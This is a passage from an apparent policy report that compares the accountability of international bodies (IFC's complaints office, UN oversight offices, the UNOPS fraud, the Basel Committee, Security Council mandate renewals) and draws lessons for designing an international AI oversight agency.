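This reasoning would protect IFC in most cases, because its projects are nearly all outside the United States. The CAO is therefore often the only place where people can bring a claim against IFC itself.

IFC has been slow to accept that it should pay for remedies. The task force found that cases are hardest when IFC has already sold its stake and lost its influence over the company. In 2024 IFC agreed to fund support for survivors of sexual abuse at a Kenyan school chain in which it had once invested. It adopted an interim approach to remedial action in 2025 and is still piloting it. The task force expects the pilot to reduce but not end disputes over what IFC owes people after it exits an investment.

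### The Cambodian borrowers

In early 2022, 18 Cambodians complained to the CAO that six microfinance lenders backed by IFC had engaged in predatory and deceptive lending. IFC's management tried to stop the investigation in 2023 by arguing that it fell outside the CAO's mandate, then withdrew the objection, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). The CAO sent its 142-page report to the board in October 2025, finding that IFC had broken its sustainability policy and that borrowers had suffered as a result. The harm included lost land and hunger, according to TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026).

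Management replied that the policy did not cover this aspect of microfinance. On 23 June 2026 the board agreed and found "no policy noncompliance", according to IFC (2026). The board still approved a "special" plan to help the 18 people. IFC would hire a local facilitator to help them seek easier loan terms, and would help them access Cambodia's complaint services. The CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned two days after the vote.

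The board then told the CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and accept no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. CAO (2026) lists nine suspended cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. Eleven other Cambodian complainants could get the same help as the first 18 if they gave up an investigation. After more than four years, the original complainants had been offered assistance, but the board had not accepted any finding in their favor.

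The board's position had some basis, because the directors approve the policy and a watchdog that read it too broadly could impose duties nobody had agreed to. The directors did not deny that the borrowers had suffered harm, and they said they would consider consumer protection when they next revised the policy. But they decided what the policy meant only after the CAO had found a breach, and they had approved the kind of investment in question. ICIJ had also reported in 2025 that the board held back a CAO report on abuses at a Liberian rubber company for over a year.

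In a statement published by Both ENDS (2026), a coalition of campaign groups argues that the CAO can no longer "credibly shield IFC from legal liability". This argument could matter in European courts, which may ask under *Waite and Kennedy* whether claimants had a reasonable alternative to going to court. It is less persuasive in the United States, where the *Jam* plaintiffs lost because of where the harm occurred and the quality of the CAO's process made no difference.

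### One office for the whole group

Two weeks before the Cambodia decision, the boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into one office under a director general. World Bank Group (2026) promised that the new office would be independent of management, that its policy would follow a principle of "non-regression" and that the merger would not affect pending cases. The suspension of the microfinance cases a month later was a separate decision, but it probably made the promise less convincing. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) pointed out that the boards still had to write the new office's policy.

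The task force had found in March that all three offices were working well overall, but it saw practical reasons to merge them. The Bank and IFC increasingly finance projects together, and a single dispute over a dam in Cameroon had involved three complaint offices with different rules.

Bradlow and Hunter had wanted one office for mediation and another, led by a three-member panel, for investigations. They argued that three people can resist pressure better than one. That is plausible for pressure from management, but three members could not have stopped the board from overruling the Cambodia report either. In July, the Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, also became acting head of the CAO until the new director general takes over (Dabang, 2026, *Nigeria’s Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office*).

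### Who could complain about an AI agency

An AI agency would have to widen the Panel's rule on who may complain to include people in any country, because a model it licensed for a company in one country could be used to defraud people in another. The requirement of direct and serious harm would be worth keeping. Patients whom a licensed medical model had misdiagnosed could then complain, but people who merely disapproved of the model could not. A data center's employees could also complain about an inspection if inspectors had copied their private messages.

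Complaints about failures to act are harder to handle, because almost anyone might claim that the agency should have done more. The Panel can consider omissions, but only where the Bank's policies required action. An AI agency would need similar written duties. If its rules required it to open an inquiry within ten days of a credible report of a dangerous fault, people injured on the thirtieth day could complain that it had not opened one. Without a deadline, the agency could always answer that it was still considering the report.

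The agency would also have to decide what to compare the harm with. The natural comparison is with what would have happened if it had refused the license or, when the complaint is about a failure to act, if it had acted on time. In either case, the agency might reply that people would have used another dangerous model instead, and complainants could hardly disprove this without access to the agency's records.

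The Panel's rules do not let people cite guidance or good-practice notes in their complaints. Much of what governments and companies have written about AI safety is voluntary guidance, so complainants would have little to cite under the same rule. The agency would have to adopt its testing thresholds and inspection rules as binding policies so that people could cite them.

The Cambodian case suggests settling early whether a policy applies. An independent lawyer could decide the question within a few weeks of the complaint, and the decision would bind both the agency and its board. The board could still change the policy, but only for later cases.

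An AI agency would have some advantages over the Bank. It could require every licensed developer to tell users how to complain and to pay into a fund for people it harmed. For as long as a developer wanted to sell its model, the agency could threaten to suspend its license, whereas IFC loses most of its influence when it sells its stake. But the agency would have to act faster than the Bank. The steps before a Panel investigation can take 72 business days, not counting the board's own decision, and the Panel has no power to halt a project in the meantime. A complaints office for AI would need the power to recommend temporary limits on a model, which would apply unless the agency's board voted to lift them.

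## Internal oversight offices and external auditors

Villagers who complain to the World Bank know how a project affected them, but they cannot see who inside the Bank approved a contract or gained from it. Auditors and investigators, who can read the files, are responsible for finding out. They can trace money and misconduct well, but they are in a much weaker position when they investigate the executive head they work under.

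### Four kinds of oversight

Suppose an AI agency buys $50 million worth of chips for testing models. An internal auditor, who is on the agency's staff, would check whether the purchasing rules were sound and whether people followed them. If someone alleged that the supplier had bribed an official, an investigator would gather evidence about that official. An external auditor would give an opinion on whether the agency's accounts recorded its spending fairly. An evaluator would assess whether the chips had improved the tests, and might be the only one to object if the agency had bought useless chips honestly.

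The United Nations divides this work among four bodies.

| Body | What it does | Who appoints its head or members | Term | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), 1994 | Internal audit, investigation, evaluation | Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | 5 years, not renewable | Secretary-General and Assembly |
| Board of Auditors, 1946 | External audit | Assembly, which picks the heads of three national audit offices | 6 years, not renewable | Assembly |
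| Joint Inspection Unit, 1966 | Reviews covering 28 organizations | Assembly | 5 years, renewable once | Assembly and the organizations' governing bodies |
| Independent Audit Advisory Committee, 2007 | Advice on OIOS's budget and plans | Assembly | 3 years, renewable once | Assembly |

The Assembly approves the budgets of all four, although the participating organizations share the Joint Inspection Unit's costs. The Secretary-General can dismiss the head of OIOS only for cause and with the Assembly's approval. The UN General Assembly (2025) has repeated that the term is not renewable, so the head cannot win a second one by pleasing the Secretary-General. Still, OIOS's *Who we are* describes the office as "operationally independent under the authority of the Secretary-General", and the two conflict if the Secretary-General is under suspicion.

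The Joint Inspection Unit is more independent of management but can only recommend changes. An interviewer for UN Today suggested to the Unit that organizations very often do not implement its recommendations.

Specialized agencies and the IAEA choose their own external auditors. The IAEA's General Conference appoints the head of a member state's national audit office, and in 2021 it chose India's for 2022 to 2027. This keeps the choice away from the Director General, whose accounts the auditor examines. But governments compete for these posts, so diplomatic support may count for as much as skill.

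### How UNOPS lost $58.8 million

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) builds infrastructure and buys supplies for governments and other UN bodies, and is funded by the fees they pay. Devex's *An inside look at the UNOPS scandal* explains that UNOPS sets its own budget, so it could resist pressure over how to use its surplus. *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge* (Lynch, 2025) reports that its reserves grew from $159 million in 2017 to $360 million in 2021. UNOPS put some of this money into S3i, a scheme to attract private investors to housing and renewable energy.

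The scheme's head, Vitaly Vanshelboim, proposed deals under which UNOPS allocated $58.8 million to companies connected to a British businessman, David Kendrick. UNOPS took no security for its loans, and the companies defaulted in April 2022. The housing projects in Kenya, Ghana and Pakistan produced no houses. Vanshelboim had not disclosed private dealings with Kendrick, which included a tennis sponsorship for his son and an interest-free loan facility of up to $2 million. In *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), three judges of the UN Dispute Tribunal found that he had committed fraud against the organization.

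Vanshelboim admitted the undisclosed dealings but argued that the investments were a collective decision. Formally they were, since a committee reviewed the proposals and the executive director, Grete Faremo, had the final say. But he supervised most of the committee's members, who had little expertise in such investments, and several of them said he put them under extreme time pressure. Faremo told investigators that she had trusted him. The committee and the director were therefore both relying on the person they were supposed to check. The disclosure rule failed for a similar reason, since it depended on Vanshelboim to report his own dealings.

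Auditors questioned the investment decisions before the public knew of the losses. In December 2021, UNOPS put Vanshelboim on leave while OIOS investigated (UNOPS, 2022). The following April, Devex reported the losses, which the blogger Mukesh Kapila had also helped to expose. Faremo then resigned, acknowledging her responsibility, and the UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023.

The external auditors gave UNOPS a clean opinion on its accounts for every year of the scheme. UNOPS's *Report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025) records the Board of Auditors' opinion for 2024 as the thirteenth clean one in a row. Accounts can record a bad loan accurately, so a clean opinion does not show that the auditors missed the problem. But a government that read only the opinion would not have learned about the danger.

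UNOPS later had the accounting firm KPMG review how its oversight had worked. KPMG's *Third-party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms* (2022) notes that the firm never received the OIOS investigation report, which was the most detailed account of what had gone wrong.

The UN Dispute Tribunal upheld a fine of a year's salary and held Vanshelboim liable for the full $58.8 million. He appealed, and in October 2025 the judges referred the case to a full bench, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025). That month a Spanish court ordered his extradition to the United States on bribery charges, subject to appeal and the Spanish government's approval. Lynch reports that the UN had recovered just over $6 million and that nobody had charged Faremo with wrongdoing.

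In June 2026 UNOPS's new head, Jorge Moreira da Silva, told its board that three years of reforms had strengthened governance and that outside assessments had recognized this (UN Transcripts' *3rd meeting* (2026)). He also cited a survey in which 87 percent of partners expressed trust in UNOPS. The survey is weak evidence about financial controls, because the lost money came from reserves and partners could have been happy with their own projects while it was being lost.

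An AI agency funded by license fees could end up in the same position. Member states would have less power to discipline it by withholding money, and its managers might build up a surplus that nobody outside the agency controlled. Its founders could require the board to approve any use of reserves. They could also require that when an official proposes a deal, someone else checks whether that official has a personal interest in it.

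### When the suspect runs the organization

OIOS could investigate Vanshelboim fairly easily because he ranked below the Secretary-General. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) had a harder case in 2014, when the accused was its Director General, Francis Gurry. A deputy, James Pooley, alleged that Gurry was involved in secretly collecting staff members' DNA to identify the author of anonymous letters, and that he had steered a contract to an acquaintance's company. Gurry denied wrongdoing.

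WIPO's own investigators worked under its director general, Francis Gurry, so the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) investigated him instead. OIOS sent its report to the chair of WIPO's General Assembly in February 2016. It found no evidence that Gurry had taken part in collecting staff members' DNA, but concluded that he had broken procurement rules over a contract. Governments then argued for months about who could read the report, and most saw only a redacted version. Members closed the case that October without disciplining him.

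Redaction can protect witnesses, who may be easy to identify in a small organization. But only the member states could discipline Gurry, and they could hardly do so fairly without the evidence. Letting a few delegates from different regions read the full text in confidence would have protected the witnesses nearly as well.

The UN itself faced the problem on a larger scale over the Oil-for-Food programme, under which Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil between 1996 and 2003 to pay for food, medicine and other needs. By 2004 the programme's head, Benon Sevan, faced allegations of bribery. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's son had worked for a company that won an inspection contract. OIOS could not credibly investigate, because it worked under Annan and its own audits of the programme were in question.

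Annan therefore appointed an outside committee under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the Security Council endorsed it. The committee reported in 2005 that more than 2,200 companies had paid Iraq's government about $1.8 billion in illicit surcharges and kickbacks. It concluded that Sevan had taken almost $150,000, which he denied. It did not find enough evidence that Annan had influenced the inspection contract, but it criticized him for not looking into the matter properly. It also found that OIOS had too few auditors on the programme and depended on funding from the managers it was auditing. The Assembly later created the Independent Audit Advisory Committee partly in response.

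Paul Volcker's committee on the UN Oil-for-Food Programme was more independent than the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), but Secretary-General Kofi Annan had still chosen its members, and it could not compel anyone to testify. The committee existed only because the scandal had grown too large to handle internally. A smaller accusation against a Secretary-General might never get an outside inquiry.

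The Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of the state of the investigation function* (Roscher, 2020) found the same conflict across the UN system, where heads of oversight offices still report administratively to the executive heads they might have to investigate. At the UN Development Programme, the oversight director would assess an allegation against the agency's head and then choose the outside investigator. If someone accused the head of OIOS, the Secretary-General would decide whether to investigate and would appoint the investigators.

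Roscher proposed that oversight heads be able to open investigations without the executive head's approval, and that governing bodies approve their appointment and dismissal. Oversight heads would serve a single term of five to seven years and could not take another job in the same organization afterwards. Each organization would adopt a written procedure for complaints against its executive head, with an outside investigator and clear duties for the governing body that receives the findings. According to the United Nations, its organizations replied that they "partially support" the recommendations.

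Roscher wanted the procedures in place by the end of 2021. The *Information Note* (2025) from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compares twelve agencies and shows that some still lacked finished procedures almost four years later. FAO had only a draft, the International Labour Organization was still developing its procedure, and the International Maritime Organization had no specific one. The agencies that had adopted procedures chose different ones.

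| Agency | Who decides whether to investigate the head | Who investigates | Who takes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | OIOS | OIOS | Council |
| International Telecommunication Union | Chair of the Council | OIOS or another outside body | Council |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Executive Board | Outside body | World Health Assembly |
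| WIPO | Chairs of two governing bodies, on advice from independent experts | Its own oversight office or an outside body | Assembly |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | Head of its own oversight office | That office or an outside body | Industrial Development Board |

ICAO's arrangement seems the best model for an AI agency. It prevents a majority of governments from blocking an investigation to protect a friendly head or opening one to harass an independent head, both of which WHO's rules allow. OIOS answers to the UN Secretary-General, who does not appoint ICAO's head and so has less reason to protect that person. Governments still make the final decision, which is hard to avoid, but they must base it on someone else's findings. José Bustani had no such findings to rely on when the chemical weapons inspectorate's members voted to dismiss him.

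### Whistleblowers and budget cuts

Investigators depend on staff who risk their careers by reporting what they have seen. UN rules forbid retaliation, but enforcing them is difficult. James Wasserstrom reported suspected corruption at the UN's mission in Kosovo in 2007 and then lost his post. The UN's ethics office decided that he had not suffered retaliation. The Dispute Tribunal disagreed and awarded him $65,000. In 2014 the Appeals Tribunal overturned that ruling because the ethics office only makes recommendations, which staff cannot challenge in court.

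An oversight office's investigation can also become part of the retaliation against a whistleblower. XUNICEF News and Views (2025), a blog about the UN, summarizes a case brought by a senior investment officer at the UN staff pension fund, who had objected to changes that he thought exposed the fund to undue risk. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services investigated him and searched his private emails and messages. The Dispute Tribunal ruled that his removal was unlawful retaliation for whistleblowing. Because he won only after losing his job, his case is unlikely to encourage colleagues to speak up. An AI agency could better protect whistleblowers by suspending any dismissal until an outside reviewer had examined the claim of retaliation.

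Investigators also receive more complaints than they can handle. The UN refugee agency received 1,236 complaints in the year to June 2019 and opened 140 investigations. Roscher found that in most organizations resources had not kept up with caseloads, and that the resulting delays made staff think misconduct went unpunished.

Late payments by member states forced the UN to hold back spending in 2025, and the General Assembly then cut the regular budget from about $3.7 billion to $3.45 billion for 2026. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) had 325 staff and a budget of around $61 million in 2023, according to UNEG's *Institution Background*. A cut in proportion to the regular budget would remove about two dozen of its staff. The effect on investigations could be larger, because job cuts give staff another reason not to report misconduct and reorganizations can break up the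 teams that check contracts. Founders of an AI agency could protect its oversight office by setting the office's budget as a fixed share of total spending, with a minimum that applies when spending falls.

### What auditors could check at an AI agency

Auditors and investigators could find that an examiner at an AI agency owned shares in a developer, that a donor had attached conditions to a grant, or that staff had skipped two of the twelve tests the rules required. OIOS can presumably already audit the UN AI Panel's secretariat, since UN employees staff the office that coordinates it. But the Panel's forty experts are not UN employees, so the disciplinary rules the UN used against Vanshelboim would probably not apply to them.

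None of this would show whether the agency was right to license a model. Staff might run all twelve tests honestly and still approve a dangerous model because the tests measured the wrong things. Similarly, the IAEA's external auditor gives an opinion on the Agency's accounts, not on its inspectors' conclusions about Iran's uranium. Evaluators could compare accident rates among licensed models over several years, but the results would come too late for people harmed during those years.

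To check a technical judgment, a second team of experts would have to test the same model without knowing the first team's conclusion. The agency could do this for a random sample of licenses and for every model above a certain level of capability. If the teams disagree, the agency should reopen the license. It should call in investigators only if there are signs of pressure or payment, so that fear of blame does not make examiners too cautious.

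## Informal networks of regulators such as the Basel Committee

A transgovernmental network is a group of regulators that cooperate without a treaty or a separate legal entity. Its members are agencies such as central banks, rather than states as in the IAEA. Auditors can examine an international agency because it has its own accounts, contracts and staff, but a network may have almost none of these. A network's decisions are not binding, so it cannot rule that a member has broken a binding obligation, as the IAEA's Board can.

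The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is probably the most influential informal network of regulators, and governments have begun to build a similar one for testing AI models.

### How the Basel Committee makes rules

The central bank governors of ten countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, a few months after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, caused losses at banks abroad. The Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by KNF, Poland's financial regulator. Its *Charter* states that the Committee "does not possess any formal supranational authority" and that its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus.

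The Committee reports to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which approves the Committee's charter, sets the general direction of its work and appoints its chair for a three-year term, renewable once. The group consists of the heads of the agencies that sit on the Committee, so its members supervise their own deputies and no outsider has a say.

Most of the Committee's best-known rules concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first Basel accord, of 1988, a bank needed capital worth at least 8 percent of its assets, with safer assets counting for less. An ordinary business loan of $1 million required $80,000 of capital, while a home mortgage of the same size counted at half and required $40,000. In 2004 the Committee agreed Basel II, which let large banks use their own models to estimate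 how risky their loans were, and therefore how much capital they needed.

Before adopting a standard, the Committee must publish a draft and invite comments, normally for 90 days. It publishes each response unless the respondent asks for confidentiality. Members are then expected to put the final text into national law by an agreed date, through their own country's rule-making process. In the European Union, the European Parliament and national governments must pass legislation to do this. In the United States, the banking agencies can usually write the rules themselves under powers Congress has already given them.

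### Whether answering at home is enough

The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter defended networks of regulators in *The Real New World Order* (1997). Their members are national officials who answer to superiors, legislatures and courts at home, and what they agree abroad has no legal force until their own country adopts it. She argued that citizens therefore keep control, provided they hold officials to account as strictly for their work abroad as for their work at home, and that a network needs no court or assembly of its own. Later, in *A New World Order* (2004), she also proposed that networks make their work more visible and that legislators form networks too.

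Critics reply that legislatures see a Basel standard only after regulators from 28 jurisdictions have settled it, when changing one clause means departing from a deal that everyone else has accepted. Politicians can sometimes influence a standard before then. In 2001 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, called the draft of Basel II unacceptable because it would make loans to small firms more expensive. The Committee lowered the capital required for such loans the following year. But few countries have as much influence as Germany, and heads of government rarely get involved in banking rules.

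Countries outside the Committee have a stronger complaint. No developing country had a seat until 2009, yet more than 80 non-member countries said in a 2006 survey that they intended to adopt Basel II. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* notes that non-members still widely apply the Committee's standards. Their parliaments can reject the standards, but the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess bank supervision against the Committee's principles, and foreign regulators may distrust banks that follow looser rules. The Committee has since admitted Brazil, China, India and others, and its charter commits it to consulting non-members, but they still have no part in the consensus by which it makes decisions.

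No one can sue the Basel Committee, because it has no legal personality, and no legislature can dismiss its chair. A bank can challenge its own country's version of a standard in court, but the judges can annul only that version. The Committee's standard would remain in place, much as Yassin Kadi stayed on the UN sanctions list after European courts ruled in his favor.

Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law: The View from Basel*, acknowledge that the Committee has many of the features critics lament, but argue that its process contains a structure of administrative law that could be a model for more accountable international rule-making. The Committee gives notice of its plans and takes comments, as Kingsbury et al. would want. *Response to Richard Stewart* agrees that global regulators increasingly follow such practices, but adds that this does not make them legitimate in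 the way a free election would. Who uses the procedures also matters, because a large bank can afford to analyze a technical draft and most of its customers cannot.

### How much influence banks have had

The Committee held three rounds of consultation on Basel II between 1999 and 2003, and banks lobbied heavily throughout. Lall (2009) argues that large international banks captured the process and that Basel II was an underlying cause of the financial crisis. In one example of what could go wrong, the British bank Northern Rock got its regulator's permission in the summer of 2007 to use its own models under Basel II. The bank then announced a higher dividend because it needed less capital. By September, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

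Northern Rock, though, failed mainly because it ran out of funding, not because its loans went bad. American commercial banks had not yet switched to Basel II when the crisis began, although the big investment banks were already calculating capital in a similar way. Basel II protected poorly against the crisis, but these facts make it harder to show that it was a major cause.

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, tested the claim that banks had captured the Committee by comparing what their lobbyists asked for with what they got. Banks had extensive access to the Committee, but regulators often rejected their requests. The financial crisis seems to have reduced the banks' influence further. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, gave the Committee the job of reforming its rules. Commain (2022) notes that the resulting Basel III included demanding measures that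 the industry strongly opposed, but also important concessions to the industry.

The most direct evidence comes from leaked voting records, which *The political economy of financial regulation* combined with an analysis of public speeches to compare the positions of banks and regulators on Basel II and III. A regulator was 30 percent more likely to oppose a rule if its country's leading bank opposed it. The study found that the views of smaller banks did not matter, though one would expect them to if regulators and banks were opposing rules because they would harm their country's economy.

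This complicates Slaughter's argument. Regulators do seem to respond to people in their own countries, but often to the ones they are supposed to restrain.

Members of the Basel Committee also assess one another's rules. In December 2014 assessors rated the European Union "materially non-compliant" with the Basel III capital rules, partly because it had exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks in derivatives contracts with companies. The EU kept the exemption, but several other members have amended their rules during an assessment to get a better grade. A country that faithfully adopts a bad standard still gets the top grade, because the assessors check only whether it has followed the standard.

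### The American dispute over Basel III

The Committee agreed the last parts of Basel III in December 2017, and members were supposed to apply them from 2022, a date later postponed to 2023. In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements for the affected bank holding companies by an estimated 16 percent. Critics said a large increase would make loans more expensive and weaken American banks against foreign rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. A softer version in 2024 would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), but regulators finalized neither version.

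Michael Barr, the scholar who had defended the Basel process in 2006, was in charge of both versions. He stepped down as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision after the 2024 presidential election but stayed on its board. His successor as vice chair, Michelle Bowman, had voted against the 2023 proposal.

In March 2026 the regulators started again with a package that would lower requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records a staff estimate that requirements for the largest banks would fall by 2.4 percent, or by 4.8 percent when combined with planned changes to stress tests. Six board members voted to seek public comment. Barr dissented. He counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that would weaken it, and warned of a "race to the bottom" if other countries followed.

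One of these departures concerned how much a bank can rely on its own models of trading risk. Suppose the Committee's standard formula gives a requirement of $10 billion and the bank's model gives $5 billion. Basel III prevents reductions of that size with a floor derived from the standard formula. The American proposal dropped the floor for trading risk and made the formula's result a ceiling, so the bank could hold $5 billion. If its model gave $12 billion, it would need to hold only $10 billion.

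Bowman answered that countries must be able to adapt the standards to their own laws and markets. American law, for example, does not let regulators base these requirements on external credit ratings. If the Committee demanded "blind adherence", Bowman would question whether the United States should take part. Bowman also pointed out that the biggest departure made the rules stricter, because American banks would no longer be able to use their own models for credit risk. That is a fair reply to the charge that the regulators had simply followed the banks' wishes, but it does not explain why the regulators removed the floor for trading risk.

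On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve should finish the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the vote as 10 December, almost exactly nine years after the Committee reached its agreement. The March proposal had set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

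Slaughter's supporters can cite much of this episode in her favor. Americans could comment on the rules before they took effect, opponents blocked one version, and an election changed who wrote the next. But this national check came years after the international agreement, and it could change the rules only in the United States. The European Union and the United Kingdom postponed their rules on trading risk, partly to see what the United States would do. A small country that had already adopted Basel III in full had no comparable way to make other countries reconsider.

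### The network of AI institutes

In November 2024, government institutes that study and test advanced AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), its members came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the United Kingdom also became the network's coordinator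 and helps guide work on shared testing methods.

The main founding text of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, its *Mission statement*, is much looser than the Basel Committee's charter. It consists largely of sentences that begin "we intend" or "we plan". It names four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries.

| | Basel Committee | AI network |
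|---|---|---|
| Members | Central banks and bank supervisors | AI institutes and offices, few of which are regulators |
| How members decide | By consensus | Not set out in the mission statement |
| Public comment on drafts | Compulsory for standards | Not set out in the mission statement |
| Oversight | Heads of the member agencies | No body named |
| How members check one another | Published assessments of national rules | Joint tests of AI models |

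The network's most useful work so far is probably its joint testing. In the first exercise, in 2024, several institutes tested the same Meta model and learned that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and also AI agents. These findings are a good reason to agree on common methods, since a government can hardly rely on a foreign institute's result if its own institute would have reached a different one.

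A common method could also have the same flaw in every jurisdiction. Suppose the institutes agree to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by asking it textbook questions, but never test it as an agent that can order materials. A dangerous model might pass in all ten jurisdictions. Developers might have influenced the choice of test without any bad intent, because institutes depend on them for early access to models and for much of the relevant expertise. If AI institutes behave like bank regulators, an institute from a country with a leading developer would also be more likely to oppose a test that the developer expected to fail.

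A faulty Basel standard has to go through national rule-making before it binds a bank. Most AI institutes have no power to make rules, so a test they develop jointly could come into use without that step. Governments can still redirect their institutes. In 2025, the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But ministers are better placed to set an institute's priorities than to spot a flaw in its test.

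The EU's AI Office is an exception because it helps enforce the AI Act. If the EU acted against a developer on the basis of a flawed joint test, the developer could go to court. But if a dangerous model passed the test, its developer would have no reason to sue, and people outside the company would seldom know enough to do so.

The lack of formal controls matters less while the tests remain voluntary, and the Basel Committee's full procedure would be too slow for models that change every few months. The network could invite comments on a method for a few weeks, publish what developers had asked for, and keep the test questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them. It would need stricter rules once a government made a joint test a condition for selling a model. Each institute should keep running at least one test of its own design on every important model, because if they all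 use the same test, they are unlikely to discover what it misses.

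## Sunset clauses, mandate renewals and periodic reviews

The Basel Committee has worked since 1974 without any government having to vote on whether it should continue. Founders can write rules that make this question come up regularly. A sunset clause ends the body on a set date unless its members renew it. A renewable mandate has the same legal effect, but members expect to renew it, often every year, as the UN Security Council does with many peacekeeping missions. A review clause requires someone to review the body by a certain date, but the body continues even if the review never happens or leads to nothing.

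Sunset clauses, mandate renewals and periodic reviews are all supposed to make members reconsider the body they created. If members cannot agree, a body with a sunset clause or a renewable mandate ends, while one with a review clause continues.

### Which way a veto works

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. One permanent member can therefore block a resolution on the future of an inspectorate even if the other 14 members support it.

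| | Inspectorate ends unless the Council renews it | Inspectorate continues unless the Council ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 want to keep it, one permanent member wants to end it | It ends | It continues |
| 14 want to end it, one permanent member wants to keep it | It ends | It continues |

The result in each column is the same whatever the 14 want. The default chosen when the Council created the inspectorate in effect determines which governments can later get their way by refusing to agree.

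The UN Security Council has had trouble both with measures that continue until it ends them and with measures that lapse unless it renews them. In 1990 it imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. By the late 1990s Russia, France and China wanted to ease or lift the sanctions, but the United States and Britain could block this, and most of the sanctions lasted until 2003. In 2000 the Council began putting end dates on some new sanctions.

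Members can block a renewal without a formal veto. Under a consensus rule any single member can do it, and under a two-thirds rule a blocking minority can. If the IAEA's Board had to renew its inspectors' mandate by the two-thirds majority it needs for a budget, 12 governments could end the mandate by voting against renewal.

### Monitors that ended with a Russian veto

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2016 the team blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks, but Russia, the Syrian government's ally, still agreed to extend its mandate for another year.

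The team then investigated an attack that had killed dozens of people in the opposition-held town of Khan Sheikhoun. Its report was due by 26 October 2017. Russia wanted to discuss the report before voting on an extension, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*, and vetoed an early renewal on 24 October. Two days later the team blamed the Syrian government for the attack. On 16 November Russia vetoed a second renewal, and a rival draft from Bolivia also failed. The next day Japan proposed extending the mandate by 30 days while the Secretary-General prepared proposals on the team's structure and methods. Japan's draft received 12 votes in favor (United Nations, 2017), but Russia vetoed it too, and the team had to stop work.

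Russia argued that the investigation needed substantial reform, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* explains. This criticism had some basis, since the investigators had not visited Khan Sheikhoun. But the Japanese draft offered time to discuss such reforms, so Russia's veto of it suggests that Russia objected more to the findings than to the methods.

The North Korea case is similar. In 2009 the Council set up a panel of eight experts to report on how well countries were enforcing its sanctions. It kept renewing the panel's mandate for 14 years, with Russia's support. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed. A few weeks earlier, the panel had said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*). The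 American ambassador Robert Wood called the veto an effort to "bury the panel's reporting" on Russia's own conduct, according to VOA's *Russia Pays Back the DPRK at the UN*.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the sanctions had proven irrelevant to restraining North Korea's nuclear program, according to the Associated Press (2024). Even if he is right, it is still useful to know who is breaking them. Russia also complained that the panel focused on trivial matters, which is hard to accept given that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks worth about $3 billion (The Korea Times, 2024).

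The sanctions themselves remained in force because they had no end date. Before the vote, Russia had wanted the Council to require that they be renewed annually too, but other members refused. If they had agreed, Russia could have ended the sanctions a year later as easily as it ended the monitoring. The founders of an AI agency could make the same mistake by permanently banning certain models but giving the inspectors who enforce the ban a one-year mandate. If a veto then blocked the inspectors' renewal, the ban would remain in force with nobody checking for violations.

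Other governments partly replaced both monitors. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed a team to monitor the North Korea sanctions. The team can publish much of what the old panel could, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia can more easily dismiss it as a group of American allies.

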